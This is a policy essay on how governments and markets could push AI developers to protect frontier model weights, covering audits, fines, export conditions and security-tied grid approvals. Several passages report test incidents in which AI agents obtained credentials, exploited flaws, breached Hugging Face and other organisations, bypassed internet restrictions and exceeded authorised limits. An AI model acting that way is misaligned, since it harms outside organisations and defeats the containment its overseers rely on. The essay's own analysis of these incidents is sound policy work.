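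### Do firms already have reason enough?

One argument against government involvement is that developers already want to protect assets worth billions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out this view: developers have money and technical expertise, a breach would damage their reputation, and several have published security commitments that the law did not require.

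The invented example depends heavily on the assumed $2 billion loss. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. If a theft permanently cut that value by just 0.3%, shareholders would lose $5.1 billion. Avoiding a 10% chance of that loss would be worth $510 million, so Anthropic would buy the $500 million measure on its own.

This is a good reason to expect solid basic security from valuable companies, but a weaker reason to expect higher levels of security. If the next measure also lowers the chance of theft by ten points but costs $1 billion, Anthropic would decline it, even though society would still gain a net $1 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that, for SL5, each layer costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

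Mitch and colleagues also doubt that developers will keep voluntary commitments under competitive pressure. Former employees of leading developers have described security as an afterthought in the rush to build better models. These accounts may be one-sided, but the published commitments vary widely in when they require stricter security and which standards they follow.

### Which customers ask for security

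Customers could also make security pay. Gertz and Kilcrease divide the market for AI into four parts and ask how much safety and security each would demand:

| Who uses the AI | Demand for safety and security | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Fairly strong, especially in regulated industries | Buyers struggle to compare products |
| Consumers | Weak | They don't bear most of the wider harm |
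| Governments | Strong, particularly for military use | They may want some safeguards removed |
| The developer itself | Depends on the company | No outside customer checks |

A power company's technical and legal staff ask difficult questions before the company installs an AI system, because an unreliable one could cause a blackout, ruin the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. Gertz and Kilcrease hope that this scrutiny will make developers compete on safety. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and that revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026, although Gertz and Kilcrease had worried that business caution might keep this market small.

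Even careful buyers have trouble telling good security from bad. Developers publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but they write them mainly for technical readers, and each company uses a different format. Insurers could in theory assess developers' security and charge careless companies more, but some have instead excluded AI from their general liability policies because they can't price the risk.

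Business customers also care more about some kinds of security than others. A bank wants its data to stay private and its AI service to work, and the service still works if a foreign intelligence agency copies the model's weights. Some measures, such as strict access controls, protect both the bank's interests and the weights, but the bank has little reason to pay for measures that only protect the weights. Governments have a stronger reason to pay for them, because they have to deal with an enemy using a stolen model.

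Developers may increasingly use their best models inside the company, where there are no customers to ask for better security. Thiergart and colleagues expect in-house AI research to become a more important source of value than serving customers. A model used only in-house would be easier to isolate, because the public wouldn't need access to it. But Gertz and Kilcrease warn that the company might invest less in safeguards for a model it never plans to release, and that the model could leak anyway.

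### What the Hugging Face breach changed

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found an unknown security flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The testing organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in the evaluation, of which roughly 700 joined the attack.

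According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that said the models had gone rogue. They argue that this description shifts blame away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They attribute the incident to poor containment, which any organisation can improve on its own computers. They add that regulators have paid more attention to how companies release models than to how they use them internally.

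The breach led to costly pauses. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its paper *Path to Astra* (2026). The company spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, or about $45 million a day. If the two-week pause left a tenth of that capacity idle, the wasted computing alone would have cost about $63 million. OpenAI may have used the machines for other work, but it also lost time against its competitors.

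Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had its own reason to do this, because it had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

No law required these pauses. Senator Josh Hawley didn't open his investigation of OpenAI over the breach until September, so it can't have caused the August pause, although OpenAI may have expected something like it. The breach directly damaged Hugging Face, but publicity made it a problem for OpenAI too, which supports the view that concern for reputation can lead developers to act.

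The OpenAI case also shows why concern for reputation isn't enough to make developers invest in security. OpenAI acted after another company had noticed the attack and made it public. But an intelligence agency that steals weights will try to keep the theft secret, so the developer may never face the publicity that would make it spend more.

The August pause didn't solve the containment problem either. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, says the company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.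 Evidently a developer will give up a product launch when its own tests reveal a serious problem, at least when earlier incidents have already drawn attention to it.

### What governments can add

Some help can come only from a government. Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign state is trying to recruit a developer's employee or targeting a particular supplier. They can pass on a classified warning only if someone at the company has a security clearance. Mitch and colleagues suggest naming one federal contact for developers and making it easier to share classified information.

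Governments can also vet people more thoroughly than companies can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of private vetting, with interviews and close monitoring for the most sensitive jobs, but they leave open whether this would be enough without government involvement. The United States already screens transport workers and people with access to nuclear plants, so vetting AI staff would have precedents. Such vetting might exclude some of the foreign researchers developers depend on.

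Nevo wants the National Security Agency and other agencies to attack developers' systems every three months, with the developers' agreement, and report what they find. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a foreign intelligence service. Suppose government testing helped the developer in the invented example spend its $500 million well enough to cut the chance of theft by 25 percentage points instead of ten. The developer's expected gain would rise to $500 million, enough to cover the cost without a subsidy.

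The government would need more staff to do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has an operating budget of $15 million. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the AI tasks the administration has given it, which go well beyond protecting weights. The $69 million gap is about what OpenAI spent on computing every day and a half in 2025. Developers may also hesitate to reveal their weaknesses to a government that recently threatened one of them.

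Disclosure laws are relatively cheap to administer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the requirement may not cover a secret theft by a foreign intelligence agency.

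A published framework helps investors and customers only if it is accurate, which audits can check. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of developers, and the voluntary White House accord includes an external auditor. Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found more gaps where checks or enforcement were weak. They also warn that companies may do only the minimum needed to pass an audit. Surprise tests and protection for whistleblowers make that harder.

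An audit also has to lead to a penalty large enough to deter cheating. In the invented example, the developer saves $300 million by pretending to adopt the measure. If auditors catch half of such cases, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to make adopting the measure cheaper, on average, than pretending. The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation.

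## Designing security and export-control rules when governments do not fund development

A maximum fine of $1 million won't deter a developer that can save hundreds of millions by neglecting security. A government that doesn't pay for AI development has to offer or threaten something larger, and the inequality C ≤ B + pL helps to compare the main proposals for doing so. It needs one addition, because a firm also has to judge whether the government will deliver what it promises. If r is the chance that it does, the firm accepts when

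C ≤ rB + pL

### Buchanan and Collins's bargain

Buchanan and Collins want the government to help developers get electricity, recruit foreign talent and guard against spies. In return, developers would help military and intelligence agencies use their models and cooperate more closely on safety testing. Companies that work with the government on national security would also have to meet strict security standards, as other defence contractors do. Buchanan discloses that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

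Electricity is probably the most valuable part of the offer. Buchanan and Collins cite an Anthropic estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. Officials can also use electricity as a reward, because they can speed up one company's power supply and not another's.

Immigration policy also matters to AI developers, since 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, according to a Georgetown University study. The $100,000 fee on H-1B visa applications, which the Trump administration announced in September 2025, would add $50 million to the cost of 500 foreign hires. OpenAI spent nearly that much on computing every day in 2025, so a waiver would be worth little to it, and it would care more about whether its researchers could get visas at all.

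A government gains little leverage over AI developers by offering them protection against spies. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state has recruited a developer's engineer, it has strong reason to warn the company, even one that has refused to let officials test its models. A threat to withhold the warning isn't credible because a theft would harm the country as well.

Neither side can easily enforce such a broad bargain. States and utilities control many grid connections, and the next president can reverse a visa policy, so r is low. Developers may also refuse to do their part, as Anthropic did when it rejected two of the uses the Pentagon demanded. Buchanan and Collins concede that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy", and they expect constant renegotiation. They suggest the American railroads of the 1800s as a model. Private companies planned and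 built most of the lines, while the government organised permits and set safety requirements, such as standard track gauges and rules for air brakes.

The bargain would be easier to enforce if it were split into several small exchanges, such as a faster grid connection in return for a security inspection. A dispute over military use then wouldn't end the security arrangements.

### Gertz and Kilcrease's framework

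Gertz and Kilcrease rely more on customers, investors, insurers and courts. They argue that detailed technical rules would backfire for now, because AI changes faster than agencies can write them. Their proposals affect different parts of the inequality:

| Instrument | Proposal | Effect on the developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure approvals | Attach basic security conditions | Makes the approval a reward (B) |
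| Disclosure | Tell investors about material risks, and report severe ones confidentially to the government | Makes detection more likely (p) |
| Liability | Clarify how developers, companies building on their models, and users share responsibility | Raises the loss from carelessness (L) |
| Insurance | Support independent bodies that certify AI products | Lets safer companies pay lower premiums (B) |
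| Procurement | Set high standards that private buyers can copy | Brings more sales to secure companies (B) |
| Antitrust guidance | Let competitors coordinate on some safety practices | Lowers the cost of complying (C) |

The antitrust proposal could have a large effect at little public expense. In the previous section's invented example, a security measure would cost each developer $200 million instead of $500 million if all the rivals could lawfully agree to adopt it together. But companies that meet to discuss delaying their products may also be tempted to discuss prices, so the permission to cooperate would have to be narrow.

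Much of the framework depends on somebody noticing a failure, so it is weak against secret thefts of model weights. Security conditions on infrastructure avoid this problem because an inspector can check the protection before any theft occurs. Mandatory reports could also help, but the examples Gertz and Kilcrease give of what to report are cyberattacks that use American AI, progress towards weapons capabilities, and serious cases of models acting against their developers' intentions. Congress could add attempts to steal weights to that list.

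### Security conditions on exported chips

Gertz and Kilcrease want government experts to write a common set of conditions for foreign buyers of American AI infrastructure. Buyers would have to secure their data centres, check who their customers are, and let auditors examine how those customers use the chips. Even if meeting these conditions cost $500 million for a one-gigawatt site, that would be small compared with the $30 billion of computing hardware the buyer wants. The threat to withhold next-generation chips is also credible, because so few companies make them.

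A late-2024 Carnegie Endowment article describes two opposite objections. People who want American technology to spread quickly fear that restrictions will send customers to Chinese suppliers, much as US controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries. Others think that no conditions can make a data centre safe in a country that is only partly friendly, because its government would have physical access to the machines and could seize them, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

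For a few years, China's shortage of chips is enough to answer the first objection. The second is harder to answer, but the United States could let a foreign site have the chips and still forbid developers to keep their most capable models there.

Hardware could also make the conditions easier to enforce after delivery. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2024 paper by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, discusses chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a digitally signed permission. The United States could then act against a buyer that broke its promises, which it can't easily do with today's chips. But foreign governments already worry about sudden shutdowns after the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, and such chips would give Washington a permanent power to cause them. An attacker who stole the signing key might also be able to interfere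 with data centres around the world.

### A government-led or allied project

Belfield also explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He ranks this against a purely private effort and a project run by one government, with 1 as the best:

| | Private | One government | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
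| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they can't simply be added up, because a project that never happens has no other virtues.

Belfield expected a frontier training run by 2030 to need a data centre of about five gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the data centre would cost $220 billion. Spread over three years, that is about $73 billion a year, or 26 times the AI research budget that President Trump requested for fiscal 2026. The United States could still afford it. Spending on the Apollo programme peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today.

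Private companies can also afford an investment of this size. Belfield thought it would amount to "betting the company", which would give companies a reason to share the cost with governments. But Amazon alone now plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, so government money is a much weaker inducement than it looked in 2024.

Without that inducement, the government might have to compel companies to take part. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines, but does not endorse, a project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Besides authorizing priority orders, the Defense Production Act may let the president control who gets scarce supplies. A project that took most of the computing hardware would effectively stop anyone else from training frontier models. The threatened loss L would be enormous, but the act probably does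 not allow this without further approval from Congress or the courts, so p could be low.

Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies. It would put the most valuable secrets in one place, where a single insider could leak them, as Klaus Fuchs did with atomic bomb secrets despite strict secrecy. Belfield's comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and Lockheed Martin, raises another worry, because that programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Delays could matter more for a computing cluster, whose chips could be outdated by the time it opens, than for a fighter that may still be useful for decades.

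The strongest argument for a government project is protection against theft, since the state can vet staff and guard sites in ways companies can't. Belfield suggests starting with a pilot, a secure 100-megawatt site that developers would rent for their most sensitive work. It would cost about $4.4 billion, close to what the Pentagon requested for its own AI infrastructure, and would not require nationalisation.

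### Chokepoints or every developer?

The case for regulating chips and large data centres is that the government would deal with very few companies. Belfield notes that many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers jointly control. He expects rules on the largest training runs to affect five to ten companies, all of which can afford to comply.

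Inspection is also realistic when there are few developers to inspect. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used its whole $15 million budget for inspections, it could spend $1.5 million on each of ten developers, but only $15,000 on each of a thousand.

Chip controls become less useful if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, or if anyone can run a capable open-weight model on a small cluster. A rule that applied to every developer would also cover a small company with a dangerous biological model. Even with perfect records of chip sales, officials would not know how Anthropic stores its model weights.

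The two approaches work better together. Chip makers and hyperscalers can tell the government who is training very large models. The government can then require whoever holds the weights, including the cloud company that rents out the machines, to protect them. A lower threshold for biological models would cover the most worrying small developers without bringing in every start-up.

### Should the state pay for security or require it?

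If the government covered the $300 million loss in the earlier example for each of ten developers, it would spend $3 billion, slightly more than the president requested for all federal AI research in fiscal 2026. Taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for security at companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies would also have a reason to exaggerate their costs or claim subsidies for measures they had already planned. A legal requirement avoids these problems, and the government pays only for inspections.

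Most of the benefit of stronger security goes to the public, and a uniform requirement weighs most heavily on smaller developers. A measure that costs $500 million equals about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate, but half the annual revenue of a developer that brings in $1 billion. Besides protecting against theft, the rule could therefore shield the largest companies from competition.

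IFP's *Special Compute Zones* suggests that companies invest in protecting their sites while the government helps design and test secure data centres, process staff security clearances and protect critical supplies. This division is sensible because public money goes furthest on things that companies can't buy or that all of them can use. For example, if the government paid once to develop better security features for AI chips, every developer could benefit.

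### Published rules or company-by-company orders?

A data centre's owner may need a decade to repay its lenders, and during that time a government can impose new export licence requirements overnight by sending an is-informed letter. Lenders will charge more interest to cover that risk. If fear of unpredictable orders raised the rate on the earlier example's $8 billion loan from 7% to 8%, the builder's repayments would rise by about $53 million a year, or $530 million over ten years, which is more than the $500 million cost of the security measure.

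*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules attract investment and that uncertain liability deters it. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental rules, so it may not apply to AI. Abiri also argues that weakening oversight can't secure a lasting lead over China, because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Someone who fears losing the race could instead see the narrow gap as a reason to weaken oversight, since even a short delay matters more when the lead is small. Which view is right depends partly on whether a few months' lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage.

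Governments can issue orders to individual companies more quickly than general rules, and can base them on secret intelligence. These orders are also harder to evade than published thresholds, which Nvidia designed its H800 and H20 chips to stay under. But an order to one company can look like favouritism or punishment, and competitors learn little from it about what they should do.

Congress could get most of the benefits of both by publishing the standard and limiting emergency orders. An emergency order might expire after 30 days unless officials gave a court their reasons, in secret if necessary. New data centres would have to meet a revised standard at once, and existing ones when they next replaced their chips. IFP estimates the useful life of AI hardware at around four years, so owners of existing data centres would have time to adapt but could not follow an old standard for the life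 of the building.

### Should a licence be for sale?

Charging for export licences is defensible on economic grounds. If chip sales to China harm the public, a charge makes the seller take some account of that harm and discourages the least valuable sales. It also compensates taxpayers.

The buyer who will pay the most may also be the most dangerous. An army that wants chips for weapons design may buy them even at a higher price, and the payment doesn't stop it from using them.

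Collecting revenue can also crowd out security, because each dollar the government takes reduces its leverage to demand safeguards. Suppose the government gave up its $2.5 billion share of a $10 billion order and instead required safeguards that cost Nvidia and its customer $2 billion. The two companies together would be $500 million better off, and the public would get some protection. Securing promises of investment, like the UAE's, reduces the government's leverage in the same way.

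An export fee is easier to defend if officials first decide whether to allow a sale on security grounds alone, and the money then pays for enforcement. The government's $600 million share of Nvidia's recent H200 sales was about two and a half times the annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Congress would need to authorise such a fee, and the constitutional ban on export taxes might limit it to the cost of inspection.

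### An example: fast grid approval for secure data centres

IFP proposes faster permits and help with energy for AI developers that commit to strong security. Offering faster grid connections on the same condition would be valuable to developers, who may want power within one or two years when a utility needs several. Obikwelu observes in *The New Large-Load Compact* that such a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Anthropic has asked for faster permits and grid connections.

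In June 2026, the federal government issued orders to six regional grid operators, aiming to have requests for power handled within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. Data centres would pay for grid upgrades, and might have to supply their own power or use less at busy times. The reported conditions don't include protecting model weights.

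The largest of these operators, PJM, serves 67 million people in 13 states. It has since proposed a 12-month process that it expects to be twice as fast as the current one, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM would start accepting applications in late November 2027, so the first approvals would probably come in late 2028.

Suppose Congress reserved this process for data centres that meet RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop standard operations by leading state-backed groups. A finished one-gigawatt site costs its builder about $290 million for each month it stands idle, so saving 12 months is worth up to $3.5 billion. If meeting SL4 cost $1 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the builder would comply if it saw at least a 29% chance that the government would keep its promise. A builder that had planned for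 the slower date would gain less from the time saved. If it gained only half as much, it would need to see at least a 57% chance.

#### The legal basis

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) probably couldn't impose this condition alone. Mondaq's *Industry Participants Anticipate FERC Ruling That Could Alter The Regulatory Framework* (2026) quotes FERC's chair as wanting large users to connect in a "nondiscriminatory manner". A developer in the slow queue could argue that protecting model weights has nothing to do with the grid. States also keep control of retail electricity terms, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Regulators Order Grid Operators to Speed Power* (2026) notes.

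Congress has more freedom to set conditions on federal land, where the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* says it has full authority to do so. A law would also raise r more than an executive order like the one of January 2025 would, since much of that order depended on action by the next administration, according to Axios' *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025). There is also precedent for such conditions, as federal grid grants already come with cybersecurity requirements, according to IFP.

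#### Who would comply

| Company | Value of fast approval | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler building one gigawatt for a frontier developer | Up to $3.5 billion | Complies |
| Cloud company building 100 megawatts for ordinary businesses | Up to $350 million, against perhaps $400 million for security | Stays in the normal queue |
| Owner of a site that already has power | Nothing until it expands | Ignores the rule |
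| Builder on the main Texas grid | Nothing, because FERC has no authority there | Follows state rules |

The second company's refusal is harmless if it never holds a frontier model. But a developer could train a model at the secure site and keep a copy at the cheaper one. To get fast approval for any site, the developer would therefore have to promise to keep its best models only in certified data centres. Smaller cloud companies that wanted its business would then have a reason to improve their security too.

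Some companies would build their own power plants instead. IFP says a gas plant can take as little as three years, but the largest turbine maker has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A company that already owns turbines could avoid the rule more easily than one that has to order them.

Other companies might build abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* warns that slow approvals at home could push computing offshore and weaken American leverage over it. The July 2026 rule on chip sales to the UAE makes moving offshore easier. If the security condition applied only in the United States, a company could escape it by building in Abu Dhabi. Applying the same conditions at home and abroad, as Gertz and Kilcrease advise, would close that gap.

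The rule would give firms little reason to leave if the ordinary queue stayed as fast as it is now, because a company that refused the optional condition would be no worse off than before. But if the operator moved engineers from ordinary applications to the fast ones, the ordinary queue would slow down and companies would start to feel they had to accept the condition.

#### How officials would check

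Grid engineers would ask for a certificate from an auditor whom the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had approved, so they wouldn't have to judge a site's security themselves. The auditor would review the design before the company applied, simulate an attack before the site received power, and make surprise visits afterwards. This would be easiest on federal land, where the government may keep inspection rights throughout construction and operation, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026).

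Once the data centre has its grid connection, the government has already given the reward. A threat to cut off the power would not be credible if hospitals and banks relied on the site. The government would do better to release the power in stages of, say, 250 megawatts and require a successful inspection before each one. PJM has also proposed an interruptible service, and a site that failed an inspection could move to that service until it fixed the problem.

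After the last stage, a financial bond could deter the company from running a sham programme. If a sham saves the company $1 billion and auditors catch half of all shams, the company's loss if caught must exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Lenders would worry that the company could lose that money over a minor fault, so it should get time to fix problems before it forfeits the bond.

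#### If investment fell sharply

The incentive would weaken in a downturn. With fewer applicants, the ordinary process might take 15 months instead of 24. Fast approval would then save only three months, worth up to $870 million, which is less than the assumed cost of security. If there was already too much computing capacity, opening early might be worth nothing. Companies would lose their reason to comply at a time when they were trying to cut costs.

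Sites that had already posted bonds would still have something to lose. But taking $2 billion from a struggling company could bankrupt it, so officials might hesitate. A failed developer's creditors could also try to sell its model weights. The approval contract should specify who would guard the weights after a bankruptcy and provide enough money to do it.

A crash in AI investment could give the government more influence over a developer that needed a rescue, as General Motors did in 2009. Officials could then demand security measures that the company would have rejected in a boom, though taxpayers would take on its financial risk. Without a rescue, offering fast approval for new data centres gives officials little influence over companies that have stopped building, even though their existing model weights may still be worth stealing. Congress would need to set a separate minimum security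 standard for anyone who holds such weights, with penalties that apply whether or not the holder wants a new data centre.
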